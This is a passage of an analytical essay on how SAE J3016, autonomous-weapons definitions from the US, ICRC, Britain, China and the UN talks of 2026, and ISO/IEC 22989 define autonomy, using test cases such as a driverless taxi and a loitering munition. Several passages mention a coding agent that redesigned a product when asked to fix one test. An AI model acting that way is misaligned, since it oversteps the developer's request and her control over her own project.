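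SAE accepts much of what Bradshaw and his colleagues say. It treats the level numbers as names, not ranks, so level 4 is not "better" than level 3. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic in the rain needs far more advanced technology. SAE also concedes that its scale combines two separate matters, the person's role and the driving conditions. A level therefore means little without a stated operational design domain.

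Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, not by measuring its performance, and SAE says that no complete set of tests could verify the level. A car that gets stuck on one difficult road does not automatically drop from level 5 to level 4. J3016 is therefore a good guide to what a car's user should be doing, but not much use for judging how well the car drives.

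### Why SAE rejects "autonomous"

J3016 lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". SAE explains that robotics and AI researchers had used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Later, people stretched it to cover everything a system does, until it meant the same as "automated". SAE argues that this broader use hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles, and that a car that does should be called "cooperative". The word is also used inconsistently. Some American states define it in law as roughly level 3 and above, while other people use it only for level 5.

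The second reason comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE calls the word a "misnomer" for automated driving because even the most advanced systems "are not 'self-governing.'" They run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

The point about algorithms proves little, because the tyre-fitting robot in the previous section also ran on algorithms and still switched between goals without being told to. The point about commands is much stronger, because a passenger chooses where a driverless taxi goes and a company decides whether it goes out. SAE acknowledges that software in a taxi fleet may select destinations, for example by sending an empty car to the airport before the evening flights land, but the software does so for purposes that the fleet's operator has set.

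SAE also says not to call a level 4 vehicle confined to a city centre "fully automated", since only level 5 is full automation. Both words of Waymo's phrase "fully autonomous" therefore depart from J3016.

ISO published a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE, 2021), which also lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term. Car engineers dropped the word because their machines do not govern themselves. In 2022, the AI committee kept it in ISO/IEC 22989 for machines that might govern themselves, and put autonomy one step above full automation in a table that otherwise resembles SAE's.

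Other industries still use both "automation" and "autonomy". ISO 7334:2025, a vocabulary for earth-moving machinery such as diggers and dump trucks, covers both, and the BSI aviation vocabulary mentioned in the first section treats autonomy as a scale. A mine manager who orders an "autonomous" dump truck expects it to haul rock without a driver, not to choose a different job.

### A taxi at the boundary

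A regulator grants a driverless car's licence, but the manufacturer sets its operational design domain, so a car designed for the whole city but licensed for one district could break its licence without leaving its design domain. Suppose that the driverless taxi from the first section is a level 4 vehicle and that its maker has limited its design domain to the licensed district. The taxi has accepted a trip inside the district, but roadworks have closed the street ahead, and the diversion signs point across the border.

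The software first has to recognise the border. According to SAE, manufacturers design level 3 and level 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. A border on a map is relatively simple to check, because the taxi is either inside or outside it. Some other limits require judgement. For example, if a feature needs visible lane markings and the paint disappears for a few metres, the system has to determine whether it can carry on or must hand over.

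The taxi's standard response is to bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or in some circumstances stop in its lane. In doing so, it follows a rule that its makers gave it for this situation. It has not changed its goal or its domain, even though the passenger does not reach her destination.

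SAE allows a system to operate temporarily outside its domain while it is bringing the car to safety. If the nearest safe place to stop is a lay-by 50 metres into the next district, the taxi can drive there, and the limits of its domain stay the same.

The domain also stays the same when the car asks for help. SAE distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which that person steers or brakes. A remote assistant could send the taxi a new path through a side street inside the district, and the taxi would drive it. Assistance may also include revised goals or tasks, in which case the change would come from outside the car.

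If the taxi continues its trip into the next district, it may have left its domain by mistake because its map has the border in the wrong place. Or the company may have enlarged the domain in an update that morning. The taxi would have changed its own domain only if its software had recognised the border and, without instruction or approval from anyone, started treating the next district as part of the area it serves.

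J3016 does not forbid any of this. SAE says the document "imposes no requirements" and that failing to meet the definition of a level does not make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". If a manufacturer deliberately built the taxi to ignore its limits, the only effect under J3016 would be that the taxi no longer counted as level 4. Any duty to stop at the border comes from the licence and the law behind it.

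### The thermostat near the top

The table shows where the four test cases fall on the scales. The ten-level column gives the level for one typical decision per system, because the same machine can have different levels for different decisions.

| System | Ten levels | ALFUS axes | Self-sufficiency and self-directedness | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | At least 8 for switching the heating on | Independent, with a simple task and simple surroundings | Sufficient for one small job, with no freedom beyond it | None |
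| Driverless taxi | 7 or 8 for changing lanes | Independent, with a fairly complex task in complex surroundings | Very self-sufficient inside its district, with little self-direction | 4 |
| Loitering munition | At least 7 for attacking a radar | Independent, with a complex task in hostile surroundings | Self-sufficient after launch and free to pick its target | None |
| Coding agent | About 8 for editing a file | Independent, with a complex task, but ALFUS was meant for physical machines | Very free, and perhaps freer than its abilities justify | None |

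The thermostat scores at least as high as the taxi on the ten-level scale. It switches the heating on without anyone's approval and does not report that it has done so. It belongs at level 8 if looking at the light on the boiler counts as asking for a report, and higher if it doesn't. The scale measures how little a person takes part in a decision, not how sophisticated the system is, and nobody takes part in the thermostat's decision. The thermostat also rates highly on the four-function model, since it reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, decides and acts. Only the complexity axes of ALFUS clearly separate it from the other three systems.

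The taxi is at level 7 or 8 for changing lanes, depending on whether its screens always show what it has done, but at level 1 for choosing a destination. The munition's scores also differ by function, since its crew chooses the kind of target but does not approve each attack. At level 5, it would circle until its crew approved the attack. That would lower its score for decisions without affecting how well it searches for radars or flies into them, which is a good reason to score the functions separately.

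Permissions make a similar difference to the coding agent. It edits files without asking, and the developer can read what it did if she looks. OpenHands, a coding product that asks before continuing, works closer to level 5. By Bradshaw's distinction, the test-case agent has high self-directedness because it is allowed to change every file in the project. The developer has not checked whether its judgement is good enough to justify that freedom.

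Under NIST's ALFUS framework, whether the redesign counts towards the agent's autonomy depends on whether the agent was pursuing an assigned goal. If it rebuilt the product because the test could not pass otherwise, it was, and doing so unaided counts. If it dropped the test for a project of its own, success at that project would add nothing to its autonomy, because nobody assigned the goal. Luck and d'Inverno might have moved the agent up a tier for pursuing its own project.

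## 2012 to 2026: what makes a weapon autonomous

Lawyers who want to regulate autonomous weapons need a yes-or-no test for autonomy, because a rule either applies to a weapon or does not. They have mostly used a test that the US Department of Defense published in November 2012. Under this test, a weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the particular target. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* identifies the test as the origin of the most common definition.

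### The American categories

The current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Engaging a target means using force against it, and selecting one means identifying the individual target, or specific group of targets, to engage.

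*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces the 2012 definition, which has "human operator" where the 2023 definition has "operator". The change matters less than it might seem, because the 2023 directive defines an operator as a person.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a person supervises it. The directive has a category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A naval gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off, belongs in this category because it can fire without her input.

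A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. If a pilot picks out five tanks on a road and fires missiles that steer themselves to those five, the missiles are semi-autonomous. They are autonomous if he instead sends them to look for any tank of that model in the next valley, even though the guidance software could be the same.

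A semi-autonomous weapon can still track targets, rank the selected ones and time its shots by itself. The category also includes some homing missiles that find their target only after launch. Crews have to fire these missiles so that the selected targets are likely to be the only ones in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how crews use a missile as well as how engineers built it.

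The main consequence of the "autonomous" label is extra review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before the armed forces field it, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, notably supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

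The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further input. A weapon that expanded its own search area would breach this requirement, so the directive allows little goal-setting autonomy.

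### Why the goal does not come into it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition, under which an autonomous weapon selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces this wording to the idea of "critical functions", which the ICRC introduced in 2014 to single out the functions that raise legal and ethical concerns. Modern weapons also automate navigation, communications and their own fault-finding, but few people object to that. Swiss diplomats put the same point to the UN talks in 2018: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

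A definition based on who chose the goal would not distinguish between present-day weapons. According to Sari, people in the debate generally assume that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. An operator supplies a target profile, such as the features of a certain armoured vehicle, and the weapon searches for things that match. Sari thinks it is unrealistic at present for a deployed weapon to handle the whole process, from deciding what might be worth attacking to approving the attack. The example people cite most often is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition reportedly used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that this does not establish that it ran the whole process on board.

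The laws of war give a better reason for focusing on the particular target. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at noon and a radar switches on at two o'clock. At noon the crew can check that radars of this type are normally military, but it cannot check a radar it does not yet know about. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object, so the crew cannot fully meet it at launch. By his account, the ICRC suggests that the crew must complete the check before launch. The difficulty would be the same for a very simple weapon as for a very sophisticated one, and it arises even though people chose the goal.

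"Select" is still a vague word. When a crew chooses a kind of radar and the munition finds one, both have contributed to the selection. Sari would focus less on the verbs and more on how operator and weapon divide the work, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did for automation in general. Tsagas adds that a definition based on functions may be too broad, because software not attached to any weapon can also select targets. Sari deals with this by separating autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which recommend targets but cannot attack them, so at least one person must always act on the recommendation before a strike.

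### Britain and China ask for more

In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence set a much higher standard in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft. It defined an autonomous system as one that is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can then choose between courses of action to bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight and control.

An aircraft ordered to keep a bridge usable until a convoy has crossed would meet the British standard only if it understood the purpose of the order. It would have to recognize that destroying an enemy tank on the bridge might leave the convoy stranded. A weapon that only compares signals with a list could not do this. The standard describes a very capable kind of operational independence. It does not require goal-setting autonomy, because the intent still comes from the commander.

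The effect of the high standard was clearest with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles. Once switched on, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without input from its operator. That would make it autonomous under the American definition. But according to Sari, Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that systems like Phalanx detect targets using parameters a controller specified, and cannot both detect and select a target based on their own reasoning.

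The same year, the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step with the definitions used by most other governments". It thought the definition required so much of a weapon that Britain could not take a useful part in international discussions. The criticism seems right, because a government using this definition could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build weapons that most of its allies would call autonomous.

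The ministry initially kept its wording. In 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, asked the government to adopt a working definition. The government replied in 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official one. British policy instead rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which in practice brings Britain close to the functional approach. The draft articles that Britain, the United States and five other countries proposed to the UN talks in 2023 refer to the same functions.

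China submitted its own list to the talks in April 2018. It named five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- lethality
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
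- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself through interaction with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations

If a weapon must have all five features to count as autonomous, a working off switch exempts it. Hardly any army would want a weapon that did have all five, since it would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so banning only this class would add little. In 2022 China made the purpose of the list clearer by using the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it proposed to prohibit. It contrasted them with "acceptable" ones that remain under human control.

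Evolution is the item on the list closest to goal-setting autonomy, because a weapon that expands its functions might also start using them for tasks nobody gave it. But the two ideas differ on every element.

| Element | Evolution in China's paper | A system changing its own domain of use |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Functions and capabilities: what the weapon can do | The tasks and conditions that the system treats as its own |
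| Direction | Expansion | Wider, narrower or simply different |
| How it happens | Learning through interaction with the environment | By any route, with or without learning |
| Test | The result exceeds human expectations | Nobody outside the system controls the change |

A munition that unexpectedly learned to detect radars through a new kind of jamming would have evolved, but it would still be hunting the same radars in the same area. Another munition, which could always detect mobile phone masts but had been programmed to ignore them, might start to attack them. It would have changed its domain without gaining any new ability. If engineers had predicted this change, the munition would fail China's test of exceeding expectations, even though it had acted outside anyone's control.

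The two would coincide if a munition on patrol surprised its makers by learning to recognise fuel lorries, then added them to its targets without anyone's approval. China's definition would cover this weapon only if it also had the other four characteristics. Evolution also doesn't concern goals, so a weapon could evolve a great deal while pursuing the same final goal throughout its service.

### High bar or low bar

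Most of the argument about definitions is about which weapons a treaty should cover. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. It counts as an autonomous weapon if the definition requires little autonomy, but a strict definition excludes it, along with nearly everything else that armed forces now use.

Supporters of a high bar can point out that a missile may reach a ship too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot. The ship's gun protects the crew by firing at plainly military objects, usually with few civilians nearby. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons and defined them broadly, a navy would have to choose between obeying the treaty and protecting its sailors. At the UN talks in March 2026, some delegations warned that the draft wording might also cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies can use lawfully.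 On this view, the definition should cover only weapons that nobody can predict or stop, because those pose the new danger.

The first argument for a low bar is that a family on a bus, mistaken for soldiers, suffers the same harm whether or not the weapon understood its commander's intent. A simple weapon may well be worse at telling civilians from soldiers. A treaty that applied only to weapons with human-like understanding would also not cover those already in use. And a high bar is easy to exploit, because a manufacturer can say that a person set the target profile, so the weapon did not really choose its target.

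The UN talks nearly created this loophole in 2025, when some states wanted the definition to list "identify" as a separate function from "select". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the ICRC warned that this could be read as requiring weapons to set their own target profile in advance, which would exclude the many weapons that cannot do so. That reading would have moved the UN definition towards goal-setting autonomy, probably without most delegations intending it. In 2019 the talks had agreed on wording that referred to autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target. Fewer weapons would qualify if "or" were changed to "and".

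The two sides assume different consequences for calling a weapon autonomous. The objection about Phalanx is very strong if every autonomous weapon is to be banned, but much weaker if the label only brings some rules with it. The Pentagon calls supervised missile defences autonomous and exempts them from its senior review. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, so Phalanx could stay in service under its proposals too. Even China, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, defines the category broadly and would ban only a narrow part of it.

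A broad definition of autonomous weapons, with a stricter test for banning them, would therefore meet most of the concerns on both sides. But a government that accepts the broad definition today cannot be certain that future negotiators will keep the rules light. If the rules tighten, missile defences would be the first familiar weapons at risk of restriction.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

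States have been holding these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report with a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the definition as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

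Shortly before the group adopted this definition, its chair stressed that it depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The system's main function and the purpose of its design are irrelevant, and the group had considered and rejected proposals framed in those terms. A weapon can qualify even if people choose the category of targets, but not if the people behind the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon draws almost the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

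Sari's main worry about paragraph 25 is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it. The chair thought the new words meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one drone might spot a vehicle, a distant server classify it and a launcher elsewhere fire. Five minutes later, a different drone and launcher might do the same. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to say in advance which of these machines make up the weapon, and a sensor might need a legal review simply because it could contribute to an attack.

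Negotiators have dealt with a version of goal-setting autonomy separately from the definition. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The adopted report apparently keeps a similar rule, since Türkiye put on record that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous in the UN text without changing its own mission, and states are supposed to prevent it from doing so.

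The agreement left out two rules that the ICRC wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for both rules, which were also missing from the draft, but supported paragraph 25 and urged states not to narrow it. To explain the second rule, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change its status this way. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report fell short of the progress states had made, but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

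Those negotiations have not started. The UN Secretary-General had recommended a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the convention's review conference in November was the obvious place to start negotiating one. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the convention decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By early Saturday morning, the word had been changed to "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

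The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the result is legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

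At the end of 2026, there is an agreed working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but no treaty uses it. The definition is provisional, because paragraph 25 is without prejudice to future understandings. Sari expects any later negotiations to return to the questions the definition leaves open.

### The munition under each definition

The crew of the loitering munition from the first section chooses which area the weapon patrols and which kind of radar it attacks. Sari writes that Harpy, a similar weapon, compares the emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks when it finds a match, without anyone confirming the target.

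| Definition | Is the munition autonomous? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Yes | It selects the individual radar after launch |
| ICRC | Yes | It selects and engages without human intervention |
| Britain, 2017 | No | It matches signals and does not need to understand intent |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only certain radars and does not evolve |
| UN, paragraph 25 | Yes | It can identify, select and engage a radar, and the attack can kill the radar's crew |

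Under the American directive, the munition is not semi-autonomous, because the crew's instructions, "radars of this kind in this area", describe a class of targets, not a specific group. If the crew could call off an attack in time, the US Department of Defense might classify the munition as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would still need senior review if American forces wanted it, because the exemption covers the defence of bases, ships and vehicles, and this weapon seeks out radars to attack.

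The munition meets two of China's criteria, because it is lethal and nobody intervenes while it works. It meets a third only if the crew cannot recall it. The other criteria require that it attack regardless of target, which it does not, and that it learn, which nothing in the test case suggests. China's definition would therefore exempt Harpy. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that some analysts consider Harpy a lethal autonomous weapon, and that Israel has exported it to countries including Chile and China.

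Paragraph 25 is harder to apply if the crew already knows about a particular radar and sends the munition to destroy it. The exception for a specific target seems to take this mission outside the definition. But the munition can still find a target by itself, and the chair said that capability is what matters. The UN text does not make clear whether the same munition can be an autonomous weapon on one mission but not on another. The American rules allow a similar change for some homing missiles, but they base it on what a weapon is intended to do.

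The other three test cases are not weapons, so the American, ICRC, Chinese and UN definitions do not apply to them. Even with explosives attached, the thermostat would not count as an autonomous weapon. It would resemble a mine, which reacts to a stimulus without choosing between targets, and Sari reports that states generally keep mines out of the discussion. An armed version of the taxi would be semi-autonomous under the directive if its passenger named the individual target, and autonomous if she named only a type of target and left the taxi to find one. The coding agent would remain outside the directive even if its developer told it to break into an enemy's network, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

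The British standard of 2017 is the only one that can be applied to all four systems without imagining weapons on them, and it reverses their order. The munition and the thermostat fail it. The taxi probably does too, because it needs only an address and doesn't have to understand why the passenger is travelling. The coding agent has the best claim to autonomy under this standard because it can work out what a developer is trying to achieve from a loosely worded request. However, redesigning a product when she wanted one test repaired suggests that it did not understand her intent very well.

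## 2018 to 2026: how ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international vocabulary for artificial intelligence, defines a system as autonomous only if it can change its goal or the domain people intended it for. None of the weapons definitions requires a machine to choose its own goal, and this definition comes much closer to requiring it.

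The vocabulary comes from SC 42, an AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed its founding that May. By 2025, it had 75 national standards bodies as members, 49 of them full participants, and more than 800 experts took part in its work. ISO and IEC published the vocabulary as ISO/IEC 22989 in July 2022.

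### What a vocabulary standard is for

A vocabulary standard defines terms so that other documents can use them without defining them again. Suppose a city buys cameras that count pedestrians, and the contract calls the system "automated". If the contract also cites ISO/IEC 22989, the city and its supplier have less to argue about if they disagree over whether someone should be watching the screen. The vocabulary sets no rules for how products are built, and a manufacturer that calls its vacuum cleaner "autonomous" is only using the word in another sense.

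The definitions apply "for the purposes of this document", and ISO does not use them everywhere. In a ship vocabulary published the same year, ISO (2022) applies "autonomy" to equipment that engineers have designed and verified to run under automation, without human assistance, in certain conditions. A ferry that crosses a harbour without help from its crew could therefore be autonomous in the ship vocabulary but only automated in the AI vocabulary.

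The European standards bodies adopted the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary in 2023. Its terms also apply throughout ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification usually called TS 8200.

The introduction to the vocabulary explains that words such as "knowledge", "learning" and "decisions" are not meant to make machines sound human. It adds that some AI systems can "rudimentarily simulate" such characteristics. "Goal" is best read the same way, as a description of what a system works towards.

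### The definition word by word

Entry 3.1.5 covers both "autonomy" and "autonomous". It applies to a system that is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight".

*Capable* means that a system can be autonomous before it has changed anything. But a system's capabilities depend on what counts as part of it. A language model may be able to take up a project of its own, while the product built around it lacks that ability because every action outside one folder is blocked. People run the product, not the bare model, so the product seems the right thing to classify. An engineer could then make the product autonomous by deleting the folder restriction, without changing the model.

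*Modifying* requires the system itself to make the change, so a taxi company's map update does not count. A programmed switch between jobs is less clear. Suppose a garden robot mows the lawn in summer and clears snow in winter, changing over on its own. It has swapped one goal for another if its goals are "mow" and "clear snow", but it has kept the same goal all year if that goal is "keep the garden usable". The broader description is better because the makers planned both jobs and the changeover, and the narrower one would also make a washing machine autonomous for switching from washing to spinning.

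The word *intended* does not specify whose intention matters. It presumably refers to the people who make or deploy the system, but a machine cannot modify what they intended. If a driverless taxi began taking tourists to the coast, outside the district its company had in mind, the company's intention would stay the same. The phrase works better as shorthand for a system that can leave the domain people intended and adopt another. "Intended domain" might also mean a record inside the machine, such as a map with a border that the software could redraw. Engineers could test for that more easily, but a machine without such a record could still take on work that nobody meant it to do.

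The definition also leaves unclear whether "intended" applies to "goal" as well as to "domain of use". If it does, the relevant goal is the one people meant the system to have; otherwise, it is the one the system is actually pursuing. Suppose a shop wants its pricing software to maximise profit, but a programmer's mistake makes it maximise sales. If the software later switched to profit by itself, it would have changed the goal it was pursuing but not the goal its owners intended.

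*Domain of use or goal* means that a change to either one is enough for autonomy. A program built to translate weather reports might start accepting medical letters. Its goal would still be translation, but it could be autonomous because its domain had changed. Totschnig, who is concerned with final goals, would not count this as autonomy. The vocabulary's general terms include "task" and "planning" but not "goal", so ISO/IEC do not specify which level of goal has to change. If changing an instrumental goal were enough, almost any software that revises its plans would be autonomous. The definition therefore separates autonomy from ordinary planning only if "goal" means something near the top of the hierarchy.

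*External* is broader than "human", since a separate safety program can also control a machine. TS 8200 extends this to programs inside the same product. It treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible, and counts the second as an external agent. A vacuum cleaner with a built-in program that blocks any change of task would therefore be under external control even when nobody is home.

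In the definition of autonomy, "system" also has to mean the machine without its staff. TS 8200 takes a general definition of "system" from systems engineering, with a note that a complete system includes the personnel required to operate it. If the control-room staff were part of the taxi system, their decision to serve another district would count as a change the system had made by itself, and any ordinary taxi firm would be autonomous.

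### Watched but never corrected

The phrase "without external intervention, control or oversight" can be read in two ways. For example, a warehouse robot has the job of moving boxes but can also start repacking them by size without being asked. A guard watches it on camera all night and has a stop button, but never presses it.

On what could be called the ability reading, the robot is autonomous because it can take up repacking without anyone's help or approval. The guard's presence makes no difference as long as the robot does not need her. On the circumstances reading, the robot must be free of intervention, control and oversight when it makes the change. The guard only oversees the robot, but that is enough to stop it from being autonomous until she goes home at six in the morning.

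This last result is odd, because ISO/IEC call autonomy a "characteristic of a system", and characteristics don't normally depend on whether a guard is on duty. "Capable" also favours the ability reading, since a robot keeps its abilities while somebody watches it. But the ability reading makes the word "oversight" nearly redundant, because almost any machine that could change its goal could do so without oversight. On the circumstances reading, all three nouns add something to the definition.

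TS 8200 offers some support for the circumstances reading. Its introduction warns of unwanted consequences if people permit an AI system to act without any external intervention, control or oversight. Here the phrase describes the conditions under which people run a system, not something the system can do. The same subcommittee wrote both documents, so it may have meant the phrase the same way in the definition, although an introduction to a later document is not much evidence.

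Outside readers have divided along similar lines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, reads the ISO/IEC entry as defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. On that reading, the guard would matter a great deal. The catalogue contrasts the entry with definitions based on a system's ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it, and then uses separate scales for supervision and capability. bidt instead takes the entry to mean that a system decides which goal it pursues as well as how to achieve it, which emphasizes the change of goal.

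Each summary leaves out half of the definition. A broken street lamp flickering in an abandoned village has no oversight, but it cannot change its goal. The catalogue's capability scale does not cover the missing half either, although its highest level is for systems that can modify or replicate themselves. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster has modified itself but may still be doing the same job.

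### Automated, heteronomous or neither

The definition of autonomy is easier to assess alongside nearby entries. Under entry 3.1.7, a system is automated if it functions without human intervention in specified conditions. ISO/IEC adapted this definition from an older information technology vocabulary, replacing "equipment" with "system". A lift is automated because it runs between floors without an operator, as long as the load is within its limit. The entry rules out only intervention, so a factory robot is still automated when a supervisor is watching it.

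Entry 3.1.1 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. The entry does not specify where the goals come from, so an agent may have been given all its goals by people and be unable to change them. Such an agent is automated but not autonomous. Robots, which the standard defines as automation systems that perform "intended tasks" in the physical world, can also be automated without being autonomous.

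Entry 3.1.16 defines heteronomy as the characteristic of a system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". The entry for autonomy uses the same three nouns, but autonomy also requires the ability to change a goal or domain. Heteronomy has no matching condition, so the two terms are not exact opposites. The table sets out the four combinations.

| Can change its goal or domain | Under outside constraint | Circumstances reading | Ability reading |
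|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Yes | Yes | Heteronomous | Both, if it can make the change unaided |
| No | Yes | Heteronomous | Heteronomous |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

The bottom row includes some ordinary machines. One example would be a solar-powered buoy that still measures the sea temperature and transmits it every hour after its owner has gone bankrupt, though nobody receives the signals or can send it instructions. The buoy is automated but not autonomous, because it can only measure and transmit. It isn't heteronomous either, because no outside party intervenes in its work, controls it or oversees it. Kant, by contrast, treated heteronomy as the opposite of autonomy.

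The phrase "operating under" suggests a constraint that applies while the machine runs, so the engineers' work on the buoy's program, which ended years ago, would not count. If past programming did count as external control, every machine that people had designed would be heteronomous, and no such machine could be autonomous on the circumstances reading.

The warehouse robot belongs in the second row while the guard is watching. On the ability reading, it is then both autonomous and heteronomous, much as an employee may be able to start a project of her own even while her manager is watching. Readers of a report that calls a machine "heteronomous" would therefore not learn from that word whether the machine could change its goal.

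The meaning of "constraint" is also uncertain. If the guard would never press the button, her watching hardly constrains the robot. If she would press it as soon as the robot touched a packing label, the robot could start to repack the boxes but not get far, and it is doubtful whether it could change its goal. Anyone classifying the robot would have to find out what the guard would do, as well as what the robot can do.

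### Human-defined objectives

Entry 3.1.4 seems to conflict with the idea of an autonomous AI system. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The introduction describes the field of AI in nearly the same terms. If an AI system works towards objectives that people define, it is hard to see how it could also replace its goal with one that nobody gave it.

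One way to resolve the conflict is to distinguish goals from objectives. Suppose a retired teacher asks an investment program for a steady income, and after a bad month the program switches from buying shares to buying bonds. It has changed its goal, but its objective is still the teacher's income. This works only if instrumental goals count as goals, and then ordinary planning software is autonomous again.

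A change of domain causes less trouble. The translation program that starts to accept medical letters still serves an objective that people defined, so it can be both an AI system and autonomous. People can also define an objective so loosely that the machine has to supply most of it. For example, if a laboratory tells a robot to find out something interesting about beetles, and the robot moves from studying the colour of their wings to studying how they fight, it has changed the subject within a human-defined objective.

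On a strict reading, a system that drops all its human-defined objectives stops being an AI system, because its outputs no longer serve any objective that a person defined. Until then, it could be both autonomous and an AI system, since the definition of autonomy requires only the capability, not its use. This result is awkward, but the definitions do not contradict each other. The entry for autonomy also refers to "a system" rather than "an AI system", so the vocabulary does not imply that any AI system is autonomous.

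The notes to entry 3.1.4 fit this cautious view. In them, ISO/IEC 22989 describes AI systems as designed with varying levels of *automation* and does not mention autonomy.

### A single scale for autonomy and automation

Table 1 in clause 5.13 of ISO/IEC 22989, "Autonomy, heteronomy and automation", covers all three terms. It resembles SAE's levels of driving automation, with autonomy one step above full automation. This order suggests that a machine becomes autonomous by needing people less and less until it passes full automation.

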